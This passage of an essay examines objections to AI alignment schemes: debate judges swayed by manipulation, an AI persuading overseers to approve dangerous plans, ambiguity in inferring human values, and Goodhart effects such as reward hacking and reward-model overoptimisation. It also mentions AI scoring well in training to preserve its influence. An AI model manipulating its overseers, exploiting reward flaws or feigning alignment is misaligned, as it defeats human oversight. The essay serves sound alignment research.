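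The opposing debater doesn't cancel out every attempt at manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 human judges and found that slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

Replacing people with weaker AI models doesn't reliably help either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but reduced the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of mixed models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the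 time. The truth seems to have had an advantage only with some judges.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some support to the central claim. But its questions were subjective, with no correct answers, so it can't show that true arguments beat false ones.

Most of these experiments measure judges and don't train the debaters on the verdicts. The claim that training favours manipulation needs evidence from training itself, and the little that exists is mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that training through debate makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward than standard training on AI feedback does. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems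 but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### From strong persuasion to unlimited persuasion

An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would have much larger effects than these. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants who initially opposed the position they discussed, fewer than half (48%) supported it after talking to an AI. Among people who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

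But these are average results for today's AI systems, and they don't set an upper limit on how persuasive a superintelligence could be. The fading may not matter much either, since an overseer only has to believe in a dangerous plan long enough to approve it. An AI might also get many chances. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

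Failed attempts are also risky for the AI. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 10% chance of getting the AI caught and shut down, and an 89% chance of neither. If it keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. Even if every overseer can sometimes be fooled, developers can lower that figure by making each attempt less likely to work, for instance with shorter messages or more judges, or by making exposure more likely, for instance with an opposing AI.

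The objection defeats every scheme with a live judge only if a superintelligence would almost always persuade its judge before anyone caught it, whatever limits its developers set. Yudkowsky makes an argument of this kind in item 36 of his list, but he bases it on how little people know about their own minds, not on measurements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured a trend in the same direction. They tested oversight in four games and found that debate did best when the gap in skill was fixed, but every method succeeded less often as the AI under oversight became stronger. This trend makes the objection more worrying for very capable systems, but the success rate would have to fall almost to zero before the objection defeated every scheme with a live judge.

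## The objection that no finite data determines what people value

Programs learn to read handwritten digits even though many different rules fit the images they learn from, so ambiguous data alone can't make people's values unlearnable. But in a stronger version of this objection, even unlimited data would not be enough. This version comes from research on how a machine could work out people's goals by watching what they do.

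### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse and infers the reward function from the policy. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) explain that it might be better to learn a reward from examples, because it is extremely hard to write one for something like "always speak politely" that an AI can't maximise in some unintended way.

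The main difficulty is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good and is therefore consistent with anything anyone does. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic may not select the right reward, and it assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, even though people make mistakes.

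### Three explanations of the same choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They model a person's behaviour as a policy *p*(*R*). The reward function *R* is what the person wants, and the planner *p*, which includes all the person's biases and errors, turns those wants into actions. An AI sees only the policy and has to infer both *R* and *p*.

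Suppose a woman chooses between tea and coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least three planner–reward pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | What an AI should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

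Watching more breakfasts won't help, because all three pairs predict tea every time. Offering her other drinks won't help either, because an anti-rational planner with reward −*R* picks the same drink from every menu as a rational planner with reward *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains, so it isn't caused by having finite data.

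Any reward function fits any behaviour, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. An AI that can't rule out any reward function also has no safe choice. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the AI brings tea to someone who rates tea at −1 and coffee at 1, she loses 2 points compared with getting coffee. If it tosses a coin to choose the drink, she loses 1 point on average, whichever she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

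The anti-rational tea drinker is far-fetched, but opposite rewards can also explain ordinary behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens would beat. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the cards he needs. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has them.

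### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. The strange planner–reward pairs don't seem to need longer programs than the true one, so preferring the simplest hypothesis probably won't rule them out.

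Take the shortest pair that explains someone's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than the program for the pair. A few more lines turn the policy into any of these pairs:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that follows the policy regardless;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest reward;
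- the previous pair with both signs reversed.

All of these are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Even the rational pair is degenerate here, because it implies that people want everything they do. It works for the tea drinker only because she makes no mistakes. If someone runs for a train and misses it, the rational pair implies that she wanted to miss it.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't favour a sensible reward over its exact opposite. A program that maximises a reward is about as long as one that minimises the negative of that reward, and both make the same choices. The difference matters only when an AI takes one of the two as the reward to maximise.

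Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of those people has to include such details on top of their behaviour, while the degenerate account that they wanted exactly what they bought can leave them out.

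The argument depends on this last step, which is an unproved conjecture. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program, so if the true pair's program were only 20 bits shorter than its rivals', the true pair would be about a million times more probable. The argument also requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair is the single symbol 0. Still, the obvious repairs fail. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not mixtures of them.

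### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose an AI knew exactly how a person turns wants into actions. It still couldn't always tell what she wanted, because of a milder ambiguity called potential shaping. A reward *R* and the following reward *R*′ lead to the same choices:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step before the agent receives it. Φ can assign any number to each state, as long as it assigns zero to states where the task ends.

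Suppose a commuter with γ = 0.5 can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. Let Φ be 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else.

| | *R* | *R*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work | 5 | 5 |
| Home to café | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Café to work | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Total by way of the café | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 7 + 0.5 × (−6) = 4 |

She goes straight to work under both rewards, because 5 is more than 4. *R*′ adds a bonus when she reaches the café and subtracts the same amount when she leaves. Under *R* she mildly enjoys the café, while under *R*′ she loves arriving and hates leaving. Nobody could tell which reward she has by watching this commute.

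*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of a reward function an agent's policy leaves undetermined. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy gives three probabilities for each state, but they must add up to 1, so it supplies only 20 independent numbers. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state. This calculation assumes an agent that takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones.

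*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the ambiguity result from finite tables of states and actions to much more general spaces. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no method that uses only the behaviour could remove the ambiguity, because both rewards produce identical data.

### Which ambiguities matter

An AI doesn't always need to know the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. An AI planning the commute above could use *R* or *R*′. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough to work out the best policy in the environment the data came from.

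Learning *R*′ instead of *R* becomes a problem when something changes. Suppose the commuter becomes more patient and her γ rises to 0.9. Under *R*, the café route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so she prefers it. Under *R*′, it is worth only 7 − 0.9 × 6 = 1.6, so the AI would send her straight to work.

Chance makes this worse. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, each worth 1, a learned reward that values them at 101 and −99 gives the same average, so it would lead to the same behaviour. But if the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the true average is still 1, while the average under the learned reward rises to 81. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the outcome and not just on the state and action, the learned reward could give an action any average value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. This is a problem for any plan to learn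 a reward today and give it to a superintelligence that will transform the world.

Comparisons between behaviours, the usual data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, can reveal more. In a standard model of human raters, a rater who values one option 1 point more than another picks it 73% of the time, rising to 95% for a 3-point difference. The error rate therefore reveals how much better one option is, whereas raters who never made mistakes would reveal only which was better. Under this model, unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would determine the reward of everything that can happen, but only if raters make errors exactly as the model assumes.

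Researchers can also pursue a weaker goal than finding the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads a player to respond to others in roughly the right way. Data from a single fixed pair of policies can be too little even for that.

### Induction, emeralds and other people

The objection that data can't determine values resembles older arguments about what data can establish. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. People have to assume that the future will resemble the past, and they can't justify this from experience without assuming it again.

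Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in 1955 with the word "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready proved for optimisation in 1997, give a mathematical version of this objection. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other. The same is true of learning from examples. The labels of three objects alone give a program no basis for guessing whether the fourth is a 0 or a 1, because half of the labellings that fit the first three make the fourth a 0.

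People nevertheless predict sunrises, expect emeralds to be green and build programs that learn. The simple version of the objection would rule all of this out, so it proves too much, just as it did with handwritten digits. Learning works because people or programs start with assumptions that don't come from the data, such as green being a more natural category than grue.

But these parallels don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The green and grue hypotheses make different predictions, which somebody can test by looking at a new emerald after the date in question. The rational and anti-rational explanations of the tea drinker always predict the same behavior. A preference for simple hypotheses makes many kinds of learning possible despite the no-free-lunch theorems, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't enough to infer what people value. They compare their result with a different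 argument of Hume's, that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

A better test is how people work out what others want. The tea drinker's friends see only her behaviour, including what she says. If behaviour could never reveal what someone wants, they couldn't know that she likes tea. Yet people choose presents their friends enjoy, and can usually tell that a man running after a train wants to catch it.

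Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They attribute people's success to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs don't come from observation alone, so people's success is consistent with the theorem. But the universal objection fails, because it also assumes that an AI can have only data and a preference for simplicity. A builder can also give an AI some of the assumptions that people already use.

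People's success at judging what others want has limits, though. Two people may agree about what a third wants only because they share the same assumptions, which may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also mostly judge others whose situations resemble their own, so their assumptions may fail in the unfamiliar situations a superintelligence could face.

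The objection still shows that every scheme needs some assumption beyond the data. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of a similar point. Suppose a person's records would look the same in two possible worlds, but the right action is different in each. An AI that relies only on the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its probabilities of choosing the two right actions can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one world it is right no more than half the time. More records of the same kind won't help, but a reliable statement from the person, an experiment or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds would.

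### Where the extra assumption could come from

**Several environments.** Cao and colleagues prove that watching agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors, usually determines the reward up to an added constant. In the commuting example, seeing her choose the café once she becomes more patient would rule out *R*′. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments needs few of them, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that enough variety among environments can guarantee that a learned reward works in new ones, even if the observations don't fully identify that reward.

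However, these results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans, so they deal with potential shaping but not with an unknown planner. The anti-rational tea drinker behaves exactly like the rational one in every environment, so no number of environments would let an observer tell them apart.

Asking people what they want helps only if the AI assumes that they mostly mean what they say, because speaking is behaviour too. A thoroughly anti-rational person who wanted coffee would say "tea". The assumption is modest, and people rely on it every day.

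Statements can also be vague. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains robots on spoken-style commands together with demonstrations, because a demonstration can show what an ambiguous command meant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a model trained on ratings can mistake something that merely accompanies good answers for the reason people preferred them. If accurate answers also tend to be longer, for example, the model might learn to reward length. They recommend intervening to separate such causes rather than just collecting more ratings.

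People's writing is full of judgements about what others want. A novelist might write that a woman took the tea because she liked it, but hardly ever that she took it because she hated it. A language model trained on such text has probably picked up many of the assumptions people use to work out what others want. Its builders would still have to assume that these judgements are mostly right, but they wouldn't have to program in every bias and desire by hand. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

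So far these models infer people's preferences imperfectly. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly identified the preference behind observed behaviour about 63% of the time for preferences about options and 52% for preferences about sequences. Further training can also move a model away from human assumptions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that training a model on people's choices doesn't force it to draw the conclusions a person would find reasonable. Sometimes the model generalises in ways that people find bizarre.

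Examining Alice's inner workings could distinguish greed from affection even though her behaviour didn't. If she were a computer program, someone could check whether she called because of her cards or because of Bob's confidence. But the inspector would have to know what each part of the program represented, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

### How wrong the assumption can be

Any simple assumption about how people turn wants into actions will be partly false. Researchers call this problem misspecification, and it is separate from ambiguity because a method that always produces a single answer can still produce the wrong one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that a learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints when the model leaves them out. If a commuter drives only because she wrongly believes that the bus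 no longer runs, a model that omits beliefs might represent her as disliking buses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also notes that under a false model of behaviour, the recovered reward can be well defined without being the person's own.

Skalse and Abate compared how much error inference can tolerate under three standard assumptions about how people choose actions. Inference is highly sensitive to error if it assumes that people act optimally. It can tolerate at least moderate error if it assumes Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Assuming that people also value keeping their behaviour varied falls somewhere in between. Under all three assumptions, inference cannot tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the environment works. This is a problem because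 researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that nobody will ever remove all misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. But it also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which false models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. Developers may therefore be able to infer people's values more accurately without a perfect account of human psychology. How accurate they need to be depends partly on how hard an AI then optimises the inferred reward.

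## The objection that every proxy fails under strong optimisation

An error in a reward may do little harm while an AI chooses among a few ordinary plans, but a lot of harm once it searches millions of plans for the highest score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

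As a universal objection, the argument runs:

1. Every alignment scheme has an AI optimise some proxy for what people want.
2. Every proxy differs somewhere from what people want.
3. Strong enough optimisation finds those differences and makes the outcome bad.
4. So every scheme fails.

Premise 3 leaves open how much optimisation is enough and how bad the outcome has to be. Suppose a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores. Scores might rise by 20 points while pupils' knowledge improves by only 10 points' worth, which is still an improvement. More pressure might turn lessons into cramming and halve that improvement. The scheme clearly fails only if pupils end up knowing less than they did before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a similar standard for AI by defining reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such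 as typical human driving. To show that alignment is impossible, an objector needs an even worse result, in which optimising the proxy leads to disaster.

### Value plus error

In the simplest model, a plan's score *U* is its true value *V* plus an error *X*. An AI that picks the plan with the highest score therefore favours plans with large positive errors as well as plans with high value.

Suppose the value *V* and the error *X* are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0. Then, on average, half of any score is value, so a plan that scores 6 is worth 3 and a plan that scores 8 is worth 4. If the variances differ, the average share that is value is Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)). For example, if the errors have three times the variance of the values, a quarter of the score is value. On average, a high-scoring plan is worth less than its score, but a higher score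 still means a better plan.

That can change if huge errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, unlike adult height. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether optimisation achieves anything can depend on the tail of the error.

The table shows what happens if an AI picks at random among all plans that score above a cut-off. True value follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has the same distribution in the middle column. In the last column, the error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³.

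| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A plan can score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value near 0 and an error near 10. If value and error both follow a normal distribution, the first combination is much more likely, so true value rises with the score. With the heavy-tailed error, one plan in 1,000 has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 3 million has a value above 5. Almost every plan that reaches a high cut-off then does so because of error, and the average value of these plans falls back to that of a random plan.

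Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in this model optimisation merely achieves nothing. In the normal case, only about one plan in 1.3 trillion scores 10 or more, so the AI would have to search for a very long time to find one.

Developers usually try to prevent extreme errors by penalising a model's KL divergence from the model they started with. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the trained model gives answer *x* with probability *P*(*x*) and the original gives it with probability *Q*(*x*), the divergence is the sum of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all answers.

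Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. With the error in the last column, a model could behave normally 999 times out of 1,000 and give an answer whose error exceeds a million the other time. Its average score would rise by at least about 1,000, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.03 and its true value would hardly change. If value and error are instead independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

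Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings, and found that their scores were mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strange text that would score highly. If a model gave the best text they found in 1% of its answers, the KL divergence would rise by more than 13 and the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't.

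### When the proxy leaves something out

Error and value aren't independent if an AI can raise its score by taking resources away from something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. People care equally about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, which the paper models by requiring the squares of these four quantities to add up to no more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

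Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four quantities equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach 0, revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

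The damage stops there only if diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level you name, under two conditions. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further improvement in one thing brings less benefit or takes more resources. The second is that something the proxy omits can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

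The theorem also assumes that the AI keeps maximising the same proxy indefinitely, which suggests two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the AI to leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The second is for people to replace the proxy from time to time, for example by changing the recommendation system's goal when all four quantities reach 5. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. The AI also mustn't waste resources, because if it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny amount of revenue, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

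### Can a proxy be completely safe?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change in an AI's behaviour could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. They imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (worth 1 point to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it never scores a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

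Even this second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Under one policy, the robot always cleans only the attic. Under another, it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom as well. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.5 on average, but their true values are 1 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an AI can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

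The cleaning robot shows why this doesn't prove the objection. A robot that maximises the second proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, so its owner gets at least 2 of the 3 possible points. The proxy ranks some mediocre policies wrongly but still leads to a good one. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to cause hacking. They also prove that if an AI chooses from a finite set of policies, some useful proxy that doesn't match the true reward is unhackable.

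Guarantees are easier to get under the weaker standard of *Correlated Proxies*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a proxy corrected with feedback does no worse than a reference policy.

### Where the peak is

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

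One of their methods, best-of-*n* sampling, generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. Its KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *R* is 0 for the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. At twice that distance, *d* = α/β, the reward is back to 0, and beyond that the optimised model does worse than the original.

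For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the reward would peak at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The reward would return to 0 at *d* = 5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall after the peak, because they only make the true reward grow more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length might keep rewarding it long after extra words stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data generally led to better results. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning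 instead of best-of-*n*, the reward followed a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*). A KL penalty helped about as much as stopping training early.

Some newer methods train a model directly on comparisons between answers, without building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so removing the explicit proxy doesn't remove the problem.

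Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the gain depends on the amount of training data. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with up to 4 billion. The gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. This formula fitted their results with an *R*² of 97% to 99%.

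Past a certain point, more optimisation doesn't help without more data, and data helps very slowly. If data is the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion, because log *M* has to be four times as large. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow in line with log *M*, since a larger divergence risks overoptimisation. They also cite a 2026 theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues that is closer to what the objector fears, in which an agent that pursues an outcome across a huge range of possibilities probably causes a catastrophe.

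In both sets of experiments, the "true" reward came from another AI model, and the systems were far smaller than today's leading ones. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for an AI that can deliberately manipulate its proxy, for instance by fooling a human judge.

### Proxies that survive pressure

If premise 3 applied to ordinary amounts of optimisation, many familiar measures would be useless. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies for nine settings. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five settings but not in the other four.

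Students who want good marks put constant pressure on exams, and some cram or cheat. But it is hard to pass a calculus exam made up of unseen questions without learning some calculus, so the results still give employers some information. Examiners also help by keeping the questions secret and changing them every year.

Profit-seeking companies have put prices under optimisation pressure for centuries. A bakery that wants more money usually has to sell bread that people want to buy. Prices work much less well when a company doesn't pay for the pollution it causes, which is the same kind of failure as the recommendation system failing to account for well-being.

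Engineers often look for the cheapest design that meets a specification. The specification for a bridge includes a large safety margin over the expected load, so even a design that only just meets it will normally stay up.

In machine learning, accuracy on the training data is a poor proxy, because a program can memorise the answers. Gao and colleagues note that this familiar problem, overfitting, is itself a special case of Goodhart's law. Researchers deal with it by testing programs on data they have held back. Suppose they use 10,000 random test images to choose among a million programs that were built without access to those images. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that any of the million programs has a test score at least 3 percentage points away from its true accuracy:

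2 × 1,000,000 × e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.03²) ≈ 3%

The test score remains reliable even after the researchers pick the best program out of a million, unless the programs' developers see the test images or keep adjusting their programs in response to the scores.

These cases refute the claim that every measure fails once someone optimises it. They don't settle the question for superintelligence, because students and bakers aren't far more capable than the people who set exams and buy bread. The calculation for held-back data doesn't depend on how clever the programs are, but it assumes that they can't access the data, and a superintelligence might gain access.

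### Improving the reward along with the AI

Someone can accept most of the objection without giving up on alignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano writes that there is probably no physically implemented reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about approaches that use reinforcement learning only with a reward function that gets smarter as the AI does.

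The experiments give this some support. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model on fresh ratings at each of *k* stages increases the final reward by β*d* log *k*, assuming that α and β stay the same. They haven't shown that this works for an AI much more capable than its raters.

Sceptics doubt that the evaluator can keep up with the planner. A person who knew exactly how someone else would grade their plans, and cared only about the grade, could probably find a bad plan that scored well. It isn't obvious why fooling the grader should become harder when both are smarter. Christiano thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. But most work in those fields wasn't designed to exploit the checker, so his claim may not apply here.

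### Optimising less

Developers could also limit how hard the AI optimises. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. The abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximiser would choose the most profitable plan it could find. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those a human trader might make, ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

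A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm from its plans is at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by *q*. This bound holds for any kind of harm, even one that nobody has thought of, and whether or not the errors have heavy tails.

Suppose one in a million of the human trader's plans would cause a crash. Picking from the top 1% of plans raises that risk to at most 1 in 10,000. If profits follow a normal distribution, the average profit of those plans is 2.7 standard deviations above the trader's average. Picking from the top 0.01% raises this only to about 4 standard deviations, but the risk could be as high as 1 in 100. Picking from the top millionth could cause a crash every time.

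Quantilizers therefore work best on tasks that people already do fairly well. If only one human plan in a trillion would succeed at a task, the quantilizer would need such a small *q* that the bound would be too loose to be useful. The risk can also build up over many decisions. If an AI picks from the top 1% of actions at each of 10 steps, a sequence of actions could be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

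### Building an AI that doesn't look for flaws

Other researchers reject the assumption that a capable AI has to search for whatever its evaluator rates most highly. A gardener who wants to win a vegetable competition would wax her tomatoes if she found out that the judge overrated waxed ones. A second gardener, who just wants good tomatoes, might also misjudge one, but she has no reason to look for tomatoes that would fool her. If an AI cared about results the way the second gardener does, it wouldn't be searching for its evaluator's mistakes.

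Such an AI would be hard to build, because developers would probably still train it with an imperfect reward. Christiano points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want to maximise reward. But he adds that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any motivation might score well in training in order to preserve its influence. High scores therefore wouldn't show developers whether they had built the kind of AI they wanted.

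### Finding a proxy that doesn't break

John Wentworth hopes to find mathematical formulations accurate enough to survive strong optimisation. An example discussed with his post *Why Agent Foundations?* concerns secure electronic equipment that might leak secrets by radio. A designer could try to make the signal hard to decode, but a clever enough adversary might decode it anyway. If the signal had zero mutual information with the secrets, meaning that it revealed nothing about them, no adversary could learn the secrets from it.

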